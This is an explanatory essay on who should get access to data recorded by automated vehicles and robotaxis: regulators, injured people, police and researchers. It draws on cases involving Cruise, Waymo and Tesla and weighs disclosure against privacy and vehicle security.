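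Presumptions are least useful for preventing the next crash, since a court can presume a defect without anyone finding it. EU countries must publish final appeal judgments in product liability cases, but a judgment based on a presumption might not identify what failed, and settlements wouldn't be included. Britain plans to have an independent body of investigators to learn from incidents, according to the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

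A presumption can even make it less expensive for a manufacturer to withhold a recording than to disclose it. If the recording would reveal a faulty sensor in 50,000 cars, and each sensor costs €300 to replace, disclosing it could cost the manufacturer €15 million. Refusing and losing to Ines would cost €200,000. The manufacturer would save money in the short run, and the other cars would keep the faulty sensor until somebody with the power to inspect the fleet found it.

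## Giving regulators access to check a whole fleet

A regulator can order a recall of every car with a faulty sensor, but only after it learns of the fault. Suppose 50,000 cars have a sensor that cuts out for half a second once every 10,000 kilometres, and one cut-out in 20,000 leads to a collision. If each car drives 12,000 kilometres in a year, the fleet will have 60,000 cut-outs and three collisions that year. A regulator that receives only crash reports would have three cases, probably months apart and in different cities, and little reason to connect them.

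### What each kind of access reveals

| What the regulator receives | What it could learn about the sensor | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written crash summaries | Three cars braked late | The cut-outs that harmed nobody, and anything the writer left out |
| Safety indicators | Hard braking is more common in cars with this sensor | The cause, and any event outside the definition |
| Video of selected events | The pedestrian was in plain view | What the software registered, and whatever happened before or after the clip |
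| Full logs | When each cut-out happened, and in which cars | Data the cars never stored, and who at the company knew |
| Inspection on site | Test reports, repair records and internal messages about the sensor | Anything the company has already deleted |

Safety indicators are counts or rates, such as hard braking per million kilometres. They are easy to collect and compare from month to month, but somebody has to define the event being counted. If most cut-outs end before the car needs to brake, they will hardly change a count of hard braking.

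With the full logs, the regulator's engineers could search every car for half-second gaps and check whether the gaps all come from one batch of sensors. Logs covering 600 million kilometres are too long to read by hand, so the engineers have to know what to search for. They could learn this from an internal message about the fault, which is one reason to inspect on site.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxis to carry paying passengers, already has a power of this kind. Its inspectors may examine any records and correspondence that a carrier keeps or has to keep, according to a footnote in the CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026). But they can't examine data that the carrier didn't keep and had no duty to keep.

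### What Cruise told the regulators

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The next day Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials. It meant to show all of them a video that included the dragging, according to Fortune (2024), but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself". The video lasted 45 seconds and had nine panes, so officials had to be watching the right pane at the right moment to notice the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing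 report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some of the staff giving the briefings found out about the dragging "on the fly" as the video played, because colleagues who knew hadn't told them.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, though its 30-day report included it, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out. According to InsideEVs, the CPUC complained that Cruise had originally withheld information about the dragging from it and had given it no footage. Journalists saw an incomplete video while Cruise was eager to establish that a human driver had hit the woman first.

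The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to Luu's notes on the case, the DMV said that the video Cruise played had not included the dragging, and that Cruise had failed to disclose that the car moved again after the first impact. Cruise believed it had shown the DMV everything. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise discovered only later that streaming problems had kept officials from seeing the scene, which could reconcile the two accounts.

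Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what had happened. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and went through more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's summary, the review found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in the briefings. The firm harshly criticized the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. But Smith notes that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length while omitting those of General Motors. A regulator with its own access to the messages would not have been limited to what the report quoted.

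The penalties came slowly. Cruise offered the CPUC a settlement in January 2024 (Cruise (2024)) and eventually paid it $112,500. That September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The three payments total about $2.1 million, which is not much for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permit did Cruise far more harm, and it eventually ceased operations, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) recounts.

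A written summary of this crash could have misled readers even if every sentence in it was accurate. A human driver did hit the woman first, and the robotaxi did brake. Checking those statements would not have revealed what the summary left out, but the complete recording would have.

But a recording helps only if the regulator has its own copy and can pause and rewind it. Officials watching over a poor connection had no copy and couldn't pause or rewind. A log of the car's speed would have been even simpler to check, because it would have shown the car moving again after the impact.

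The video and the speed log don't show why the car moved. In a recall notice for 950 vehicles the following month, Cruise said its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The same error could have occurred in any of those vehicles. A regulator would have needed the software's record of the collision to find the error without relying on Cruise's explanation.

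### Finding the gaps in a submission

Some checks take little effort. A clip is too short if it ends before the log shows the vehicle coming to a final stop. If the recorder numbers its events and the file jumps from 211 to 213, event 212 is missing.

Crashes missing from a company's reports are harder to notice, so the regulator has to look for them in records the company doesn't control, such as police, ambulance and tow-truck records. If a company leaves out one crash in 20, and the regulator checks 60 crashes chosen at random from police and ambulance files, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that the company didn't report. If it chose the 60 from the company's own list, it would find none. Near misses leave no police file, so the regulator could instead pick random hours of driving and ask for the complete recordings.

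A power cut that darkened many traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how much such counts can differ. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. That evening the requests piled up and cars waited at intersections.

| Source | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Stops of two minutes or more, from noon to 11 p.m., in which a car could not proceed without outside help | 1,593 |
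| City of San Francisco | Separate incidents at a known location, from 2 p.m. to midnight, reported by the public and city staff | 42 |
| CBS News | Reported cases of cars stopped in intersections | 63 |

The first figure comes from Waymo's filing to the CPUC (2026), the second from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the third from CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. None of them is the number of roads Waymo blocked. Waymo's count includes stops in ordinary congestion, and the city's leaves out many incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency.

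The city's records contain details missing from Waymo's figures. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four cases of first responders moving stuck robotaxis. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's emergency hotline, mostly on hold. A regulator with only the total of 1,593 stops could not have identified the one that delayed the ambulance.

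### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA collects crash reports nationwide under a standing order it first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and is due to run until April 2028. It applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

Companies must report a crash involving driver assistance or an ADS within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies to an ADS crash if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related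 series of violations.

The previous version required a first report of a serious crash within one day. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the amendment "significantly eases" some duties, and Mayer Brown (2025) describes the aim as streamlining. The new five-day deadline should give a company time to write a more accurate first report. The extra time might not have helped in the Cruise case, where some employees knew about the dragging by the next day and didn't pass it on.

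The order doesn't require companies to attach a recording, but the form has a field for what data are available, which NHTSA can use to decide which crashes to follow up. Companies don't have to report near misses, or a driver assistance crash that wrecks two cars without triggering an airbag or sending anyone to hospital. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different values. The reports don't include the distance the whole fleet drove, so they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate.

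A good crash rate can hide a specific fault. Waymo says that in more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that California's DMV nevertheless barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". Several had driven into an active construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

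Both claims can be true. If a fleet encounters 1,000 closures a week and enters one in 200, five cars a week will drive in among the workers, and the injury statistics may not change until a car hits a worker.

Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May, but the DMV said the company's cars kept entering construction zones. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to such hazards safely. A description of the new fix would be weak evidence, because the earlier corrections didn't solve the problem. Waymo could provide better evidence by rerunning the recorded failures on the new software and listing every closure that test cars have approached since the fix, including those they handled badly.

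### Trade secrets

Under NHTSA's order, companies can ask for confidential treatment of only three items in a crash report: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA reasons that the police and public databases already make the other kinds of information widely available.

The narrative is the part of a crash report that matters most to an outside reader. Tesla redacted the narratives for its Austin robotaxis until May 2026, when it released all 17, including those for the two remote-driving crashes. NHTSA had the unredacted reports all along, but the public, other cities and Tesla's passengers did not.

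The redactions have continued. According to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), NHTSA data from November listed eight crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi. Four happened at under 5 mph with nobody in the driver's seat. The other four involved test cars with a supervising driver, including one that hit another vehicle at 53 mph (85 km/h) on a Philadelphia highway. Tesla redacted the narratives for all four of the test-car crashes, so outsiders can learn how fast the car in Philadelphia was going but can't tell whether its software failed to detect the other vehicle.

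In June 2025 Tesla also claimed confidentiality for its answers to direct questions about the Austin service, including how the system copes with bad weather, according to Profit's *Tesla under review after robotaxi seen in wrong lane* (2025). In September 2026 NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, which normally has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026) stresses that such an audit is not an allegation of misconduct.

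NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, according to Playtech's *Tesla vrea să țină secrete explicațiile despre siguranța Cybercab* (2026). Tesla answered by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. In November, the only substantive document in the public file was a 30-page guide for emergency crews, UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports. NHTSA's chief counsel can accept the confidentiality claim or require a public version. Test methods might be worth protecting, but it is harder to see how competitors would benefit from learning Tesla's reasons for thinking that a car without pedals meets a rule requiring a foot-operated brake.

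Companies have good reasons to keep some data secret. A competitor with Waymo's full logs could train its own software on them, and a map of every long stop would show which junctions Waymo's software has difficulty with. Published counts of stops can also mislead. Waymo argues that only an expert who reviews each stop by hand can be sure whether the car needed help.

Waymo at first withheld figures about the power cut. At a public CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, its representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)).

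Three days later the judge set out a procedure for confidential review in CPUC's *E-Mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-Mail Ruling* (2026). Any company that objected to answering in public had to file a motion with a detailed factual declaration, and other parties could respond. The company also had to publish a redacted version and give the full one to the judge, the commissioner in charge and his advisers. On 30 January Waymo chose to publish its figures after all, without giving up its right to claim confidentiality for similar data. It may have doubted that it could justify the claim in that much detail, or it may have wanted to repair its relations with the city.

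Waymo was already sending detailed stoppage data to the regulator, the CPUC, under 2024 rules set out in *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo's confidentiality claims kept San Francisco from seeing the data, so the city's fire department and emergency planners didn't know where each car had stopped or for how long. The city is not the regulator, but it needs these data much more than the general public does.

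In reply to the secrecy claims, SFMTA argues that the stops happen on public roads and the basic facts about them should be public. In response to Waymo's point about expert review, it proposes that city staff and the company review the stops together. It also wants the CPUC to decide in advance which categories of data are presumptively public, because ride-hailing companies have been litigating similar claims for more than a decade.

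The city has the better argument about the number, length and location of stops. Anyone standing at the junction can see a stopped car, and a company that worries the count will be misread can publish an explanation with it. The argument doesn't extend to source code or complete logs, which a regulator can examine confidentially. A weakness of confidential review is that outsiders may never find out if the regulator lacks the staff to read what it receives.

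Regulators also get more information when a company wants something from them. In an August letter, CPUC (2026) staff describe asking Waymo for further details while considering one of its requests. Waymo then filed details of how it protects riders during disruptions. SFMTA similarly says that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending.

### Monitoring after approval

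The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving are meant to make this exchange routine. Their in-service monitoring provisions require a manufacturer to track how its ADS performs on the road after approval, report serious safety occurrences to the authority and send it periodic reports. The authority also assesses the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and correcting faults.

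This should reveal far more than an approval test, but the manufacturer still does the monitoring. If it classified the half-second cut-outs as harmless, it might never report them. An authority can ask how the manufacturer defined a sensor fault, how many cars it searched and which events it discarded, and then check a random sample of those events. The recorders that the same rules require keep detailed data only around a triggering event, so the sample would have to come from whatever else the manufacturer logs.

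Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government make regular data sharing a condition of authorising a vehicle, demand particular information, call people to interviews and inspect premises. Each company must nominate someone to be responsible for the information it supplies. Withholding or misrepresenting safety information can be a crime, and the people responsible can go to prison. This offence seems designed to deter omissions like those in Cruise's first reports to NHTSA.

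The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without establishing blame or liability, much as the NTSB did in Tempe. They can compel evidence, but an engineer may volunteer more to someone who isn't trying to prove her at fault. She might mention that the same sensor had failed on forty earlier drives she had seen, which would prompt the inspector to check the rest of the fleet. The victim would still need a court to decide who was at fault. Routine reporting is also still needed, because a few inspectors can't monitor every vehicle. The inspectors will have no authorised vehicles to investigate until the British scheme starts.

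## Limiting access to protect the people recorded and the vehicle's security

The recordings that help a regulator find a faulty sensor also show people walking home, visiting a doctor or arguing in the back seat. Anyone who gets a copy for a good reason can still misuse or lose it. But if the data holder blurs or deletes too much, an injured person may lose the only evidence of what happened to her.

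### Who is in the recordings

Waymo (2026) states in its privacy policy that it films the inside of its robotaxis during trips and records sound only when a rider calls support or turns on the microphones. It also stores where each trip starts and ends, and most riders need a Google account to book. Irina Raicu, director of an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, says in NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that being in a car without another person "makes you think it's private".

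Someone who drives her own car worries instead that cabin video and pedal data which might clear the manufacturer could also be used to convict her of an offence or raise her insurance premium.

Bystanders have the least say. A pedestrian has no contract with the company and no practical way to refuse.

Removing names and faces doesn't always make people anonymous, because their routes can identify them. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined the phone locations of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Even without images, a record of a car leaving the same house every morning and stopping at a cancer clinic on Tuesdays reveals a lot about its owner.

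Perception outputs are usually less intrusive than video. An entry such as "pedestrian, 1.4 metres per second" reveals almost nothing about the person, yet it can be the best evidence of what the software registered. Privacy and explanation therefore conflict less than people often assume. But perception outputs also make recordings much easier to search. A program could quickly search the object lists for everyone who left a particular building, which nobody could do by watching 100,000 hours of video.

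### What the law requires of the data holder

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A company needs a legal ground to process such data. It can't ask every pedestrian for consent, so for exterior cameras it will often rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against those of the pedestrians.

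Three of the regulation's principles matter most here. Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for stated purposes and not reuse them in ways that conflict with those purposes. Data minimisation means that it may collect only the data those purposes require, and storage limitation means that it may keep them only for as long as the purposes require. The regulation doesn't set a retention period, so the company has to choose one and justify it. Keeping 14 seconds of images around a collision is much easier to justify than keeping every street scene for years in case it proves useful.

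The GDPR, unlike the EU Data Act, also lets an injured pedestrian ask the data holder for a copy of the personal data it has about her. She can require the data holder to keep data it no longer needs if she needs them for a legal claim. She could make both requests the day after the crash, without suing anyone.

An object-list entry that gives a recorded person's speed and position is arguably her personal data too, once the company can connect it to her. If courts accept that, she could obtain some of the perception outputs that the Data Act keeps from the car's owner. The company could still object that a full copy would expose its trade secrets or other people's data, and her right of access wouldn't cover the software she would need to rerun the perception processing.

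In the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, Waymo has an online form for people its exterior cameras may have filmed. They can request erasure or access, and those who request access get about 30 seconds of blurred video from the time and place they specify. That would cover most collisions, but someone who just walked past will rarely know which minute to ask for. Waymo could find them by searching its video for their face, but that would invade their privacy more than the original recording did.

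The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on connected vehicles in 2021. Under these guidelines, companies should take special care with location data, biometric data and data that could reveal an offence, such as a precise speed at a known place. Companies should also process data inside the vehicle where possible and anonymise whatever leaves it. But the guidelines exclude cameras that film public places, because national rules differ, so they provide little direct guidance on the video that matters most to bystanders.

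The legal meaning of "personal data" may be narrowing. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data stripped of direct identifiers are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying the people in them. Two months later the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR. Under that approach, a researcher who received object lists might have fewer duties than the manufacturer that sent them, provided that the researcher couldn't identify people from the routes.

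China's rules on automotive data, in force since October 2021, deal directly with exterior cameras. They encourage companies to process data inside the car. If a company needs to send images out of the car and the people in them couldn't consent, it must anonymise the images first, for instance by obscuring faces. Exterior video that contains faces or number plates counts as "important data", which the company must store in China and can send abroad only after a government security assessment. The rules therefore protect state security as well as pedestrians, and can delay a foreign carmaker whose engineers work abroad. In June 2025 China's industry ministry published draft guidance on sending automotive data abroad.

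The United States has no comparable federal law, though some states, including California, give residents rights to see and delete their data. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches but not what a company volunteers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone locations from the phone company. A passenger's trip history is more like those records than a few seconds of video of a public street is. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* reports that legal scholars consider the law on requests for robotaxi footage unsettled, which leaves much of the decision to the company.

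### Waymo and the police

Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana told reporters that the company would challenge, limit or reject police requests that lack a valid legal basis, such as a warrant or court order. EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* reported the same position in November 2026. Waymo's privacy policy is less restrictive, allowing disclosure in response to a "governmental request" and to protect the rights, property or safety of Waymo, its customers or others. Waymo can therefore also contact the police on its own initiative.

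In San Mateo, California, in 2026, two 15-year-olds were drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from a Waymo robotaxi, according to the police. Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the car and contacted the police. A police spokesperson told NPR that they had received a report of a "firearm" being shot from a moving vehicle, so officers carried out a high-risk traffic stop. They released the teenagers to their parents. FindLaw reports that the police were waiting for Waymo's interior video before deciding on charges.

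Waymo had a plausible reason to call, since a real gun could have killed somebody. But police who expect a gun may draw their own, so mistaking a toy for a gun can be dangerous. Waymo didn't answer NPR's questions, and the police account doesn't establish whether a person had checked the video before the call. The video may also be the teenagers' best evidence that the guns were toys.

San Francisco police got little useful data from Waymo about a burglary, even with a warrant. Jacobs's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* describes how a burglar took clothing from a yoga studio in January 2026 and left in a waiting robotaxi. By the time police filed the warrant in April, Waymo no longer had the interior video. It still had exterior video, but the faces were blurred. The account details did not produce a useful lead, and nearly six months after the theft the police had made no arrest.

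This case doesn't show that Waymo should keep interior video of every passenger for three months. The studio's manager described the theft as minor, and the detective could have asked Waymo in January to preserve the video of the trip. But Jacobs notes that Waymo has never published how long it keeps video, so the detective couldn't have known his deadline. Publishing the period would have affected passengers' privacy very little.

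The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes Phoenix-area cases that are harder to assess, in which another driver hit a Waymo car and fled. In Chandler in 2023, a passenger photographed the number plate, but police never received the video they repeatedly requested, and the case went inactive. In Tempe the same year, officers asked for footage twice and suspended the case a month later. In Mesa in 2024, a Waymo representative cited privacy and identified the other vehicle only as a silver Honda SUV.

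The article is unsigned and doesn't name the people who reviewed the police records. A companion piece, The Phoenix Focal's *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026), counts 43 hit-and-runs among 88 crashes between September 2020 and December 2024. Waymo reviewed the methodology and praised its rigour, which suggests that the analysis exists but doesn't confirm the accounts of missing video. The accounts also don't make clear whether officers in these cases ever sought a warrant.

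Police could have sought a warrant. A Phoenix New Times report describes an earlier hit-and-run in Chandler that left a man in critical condition. Footage from a nearby house showed a Jeep but no readable plate, so a detective drafted a search warrant to Waymo about three weeks later. KJZZ's *Phoenix New Times Reporter Examines Waymo's 'Cozy' Relationship With Chandler Police* (2020) dates the case to spring 2019. Police are likely to seek a warrant when someone is critically injured, but they may not do so for minor damage such as a dented bumper.

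Waymo has also volunteered information. After a motorcyclist died in Tempe, the company said it had given police the number plate of a car that hit him and fled, according to Particle.news' *Motorcyclist Dies After Tempe Crash Involving Waymo Robotaxi and Hit-and-Run*. On 16 November 2026, an SUV hit two Waymo cars in Phoenix. Wong (2026) reports in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that one person suffered life-threatening injuries. Soha's *SUV phóng nhanh qua ngã tư, đâm văng 2 xe taxi* reports that Waymo staff gave investigators video of the crash and that the company put the SUV's speed at more than 128 km/h on a road with a 56 km/h limit.

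Missy Cummings, the expert who testified in the Key Largo case, suspects that companies withhold footage because it could reveal phantom braking, when a car brakes for something that isn't there. The Phoenix Focal reports no evidence from her for this, and the severity of the injuries explains the difference at least as well. Still, a company has an advantage over everyone else in the dispute if it can volunteer video when another driver is clearly at fault and insist on a warrant when its own driving is in doubt. Passenger privacy is also a weak reason to withhold the number plate of a car that has hit a robotaxi, since Waymo could disclose only the plate.

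Once police have footage, the company loses control of it. After a hit-and-run by a human driver in Los Angeles, police posted Waymo video on YouTube to ask for help identifying the driver, even though the video was marked "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information" (404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*). Publishing such a clip also exposes anyone else recognisable in it.

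Nobody outside Waymo knows how often police ask it for data. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* relays a count of at least nine warrants in San Francisco and Arizona, and notes that gag orders often accompany them. Google reported nearly 290,000 government requests in the first half of 2025, but that total covers all its platforms, so it can't be used to estimate Waymo's share.

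### What each safeguard costs the evidence

Blurring faces does little harm to most crash investigations. On an 8-megapixel camera with a 120-degree view, a pedestrian 30 metres away is about 100 pixels tall and her face is only about 9 pixels wide, so blurring the face leaves her position, movement and outline visible. But at 5 metres the face is about 55 pixels wide, and blurring it could hide whether she had looked towards the car. Blurring number plates can also prevent an investigator from finding a witness.

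Training experiments give some idea of how blurring affects object recognition. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, obscured faces in a large collection of photographs and found that recognition accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, found that conventional methods reduced performance substantially, especially when they hid whole bodies. Replacing faces with realistic artificial ones reduced it much less.

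These experiments measured how well networks learn from altered images, not how accurately an investigator can reconstruct a crash from them. An investigator who reruns the car's software needs the exact images it received, since a network might react to the blur. For crash recordings at least, the data holder should therefore make a blurred copy for most readers and restrict access to the original. If the holder blurs the only copy, even someone with a warrant can't reliably recover the faces.

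Deleting recordings sooner protects people whose trips were uneventful, but it hurts those who learn late that they need the evidence. Someone who wakes up in hospital three weeks after a crash can't ask within the first few days for the recording to be kept. Besides locking recordings of detected collisions, the data holder should publish a short retention period and suspend deletion as soon as somebody makes a credible request.

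Event-only storage goes further. Suppose a private car drives 300 hours a year and a triggering event occurs once a month. If it keeps 14 seconds of images each time, it stores less than three minutes a year and discards more than 99.98 per cent of what its cameras film. This hardly affects the investigation of a detected collision, but it removes footage of near misses that set off no trigger and of most crimes the car passed.

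Encryption lets a company keep a recording that it can't open alone. The vehicle encrypts the file with a random key, splits the key among several holders and erases its own copy of the key. In a simple version, the key is the number 7, and the vehicle draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the manufacturer the point (1, 10), a court the point (2, 13) and an independent body the point (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7 where x is zero. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it can lead to any key. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

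If the decryption key is split among the manufacturer and two other holders, and any two shares can open the file, the manufacturer can't browse it alone or block the other two from opening it. But if two holders lose their shares, the evidence is permanently lost, and splitting the key doesn't protect any unencrypted copy the manufacturer has already uploaded. Getting two holders to act also takes time, which could delay engineers who need to find out whether other cars have the same fault.

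An independent custodian could hold the files as well as a share of the key. In the Key Largo case, a copy outside Tesla might have spared the plaintiffs more than a year of searching. But the custodian could preserve only what the vehicle sent, and couldn't tell whether the manufacturer had left something out. A store of every company's crash recordings would also attract thieves, and police could request all the footage in one place. The risk would be much smaller if the custodian received only crash recordings and they were already encrypted.

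A secure viewing room lets an expert examine a file without taking a copy. This works well if she only needs to check whether the object list contained a pedestrian, but not if she needs two weeks of computing time and her own software, or if the manufacturer runs the room and can watch what she looks for. An independent host could install her tools, keep her searches confidential and let her take out results but no images.

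Logging access to recordings barely reduces their value as evidence. Each entry should record who opened which file, when, and for what stated purpose. Access by the company's own employees needs logging too. In 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private videos from customers' cars on an internal messaging system. A log can help prevent this only if somebody reviews it and can punish abuse, so someone other than the data holder should also be able to read it.

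### The risk of opening an interface

An interface that only delivers recordings should not be able to affect the brakes, but it can if the vehicle's systems are badly separated. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep through its internet-connected entertainment system and reached the network that carried commands to the steering and brakes. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An attacker who found a similar route through a crash-data interface could harm many more people than the interface was meant to help.

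In 2024 Sam Curry and fellow researchers found they could register as dealers on a Kia website, then locate, unlock and start customers' cars using little more than a number plate. Giving insurers, police forces and repair shops access to such a system would create thousands more accounts that somebody could steal or misuse.

The safest design gives outsiders no direct access to the moving car. The vehicle copies a finished recording over a one-way link to separate storage, where outsiders can request it but can't send anything back to the planner. The European data protection guidelines similarly advise separating a vehicle's vital functions from those that depend on a network connection, and logging access to its systems.

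Delaying access to the data also helps protect the people recorded. Live exterior video from a fleet would let a stalker follow someone across a city. Crash investigators can wait an hour for footage, and remote assistants need live video only from the vehicle they are helping.

Detailed perception outputs can help an attacker fool the software. If she can submit images and see the confidence scores, she can keep altering a sticker on a stop sign until the software no longer recognises the sign. Safety researchers use much the same method to find weaknesses. Limiting the number of tests and supervising them would slow an attacker down, but keeping the outputs secret offers little protection because she could buy a car and experiment on it.

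Security is a fair reason for manufacturers to deny outsiders a live connection to their cars, but a poor reason to withhold a signed copy of a crash recording, because the copy can't be used to control the car.

### Who could see what, and for how long

The table shows one way to combine these safeguards. The periods are suggestions, and a real scheme would have to fit national law.

| Requester | Purpose | Data | Time window | Authorisation | Deletion date |
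|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Help a stuck vehicle | Live exterior video and perception outputs | While the vehicle needs help | The vehicle's request | End of the session, unless there is a collision |
| Injured person or insurer | Settle a claim | Activation log, speed and braking, then object list and blurred images if the cause is in dispute | 7 seconds either side of impact, with earlier alerts | Proof of involvement, and a court order if the data holder refuses | When the claim and any appeal end |
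| Crash investigator | Find the cause | Original sensor data, perception outputs and software version | From 30 seconds before impact until the vehicle finally stops, or longer with reasons | Legal power to investigate | When the inquiry and related cases close |
| Police investigating a crime the vehicle passed | Identify a suspect or witness | Blurred exterior video, then named faces or plates | The minutes when the vehicle was nearby | Warrant that names the place and time | 30 days if irrelevant, otherwise the end of the case |
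| Regulator | Find a recurring fault | Object lists without exact locations, then images of selected events | As long as the suspected fault requires | Legal power to inspect | One year after checking the repair |
| Researcher | Study safety across vehicles | Object lists without routes or identities | An agreed sample | Approved project in a secure viewing room | End of the project |

In the crash involving Ines and Owen, her insurer would start with the activation log. It would then need the object list and images to test the manufacturer's account of the van. The software first detected her at 60 metres, about 4.5 seconds before the impact, so the 7-second window covers the whole period in dispute. Images with faces blurred are enough, because the insurer only needs to see the van.

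Nobody needs the cabin video for this claim. The system was driving and hadn't issued a takeover request, so whether Owen was reading a magazine doesn't affect whether the system should have braked. If the insurer argued that Ines was looking at her phone, she could agree to release the unblurred images of herself while everyone else stayed blurred.

The crash investigator would need the original images to find out why the software lost track of Ines. The regulator could then search object lists from other cars for pedestrians who disappeared at dusk, and request images only for the matches. Neither would need to know where the other cars' owners lived.

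Suppose somebody breaks into a shop between 2:05 and 2:15 a.m., and the police think a robotaxi may have passed. The operator keeps exterior video for 30 days. On the second day, the police ask it to preserve any video filmed within 50 metres of the door during those ten minutes, and then apply for a warrant with the same limits.

The operator searches its route logs, not its images, and finds that two cars passed. At 30 km/h, each took 12 seconds to cover the 100 metres, so the police receive 24 seconds of blurred video. It shows a man carrying boxes to a van. The judge lets the police see his face and the van's number plate, but a couple walking past stay blurred. The police have to ask the judge again before they can publish the clip.

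The police don't receive the passengers' names, because riding past a burglary is no reason to suspect someone. The operator can instead forward the passengers a message asking whether they saw anything. The warrant also doesn't let police search the fleet's object lists for everyone who visited the street that week.

Asking a judge twice takes time, so in a kidnapping the operator should be able to release the plate number at once and have a judge review the decision within two days. The operator should also have to record who decided that the emergency was real and what they had seen on the video.

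If the two cars had kept images only around triggering events, the police would have received nothing, which would have been a real loss to the shopkeeper. But the cars filmed the street to drive along it safely, and requiring them to keep the video in case of a burglary would mean storing the movements of everyone else who walked there.
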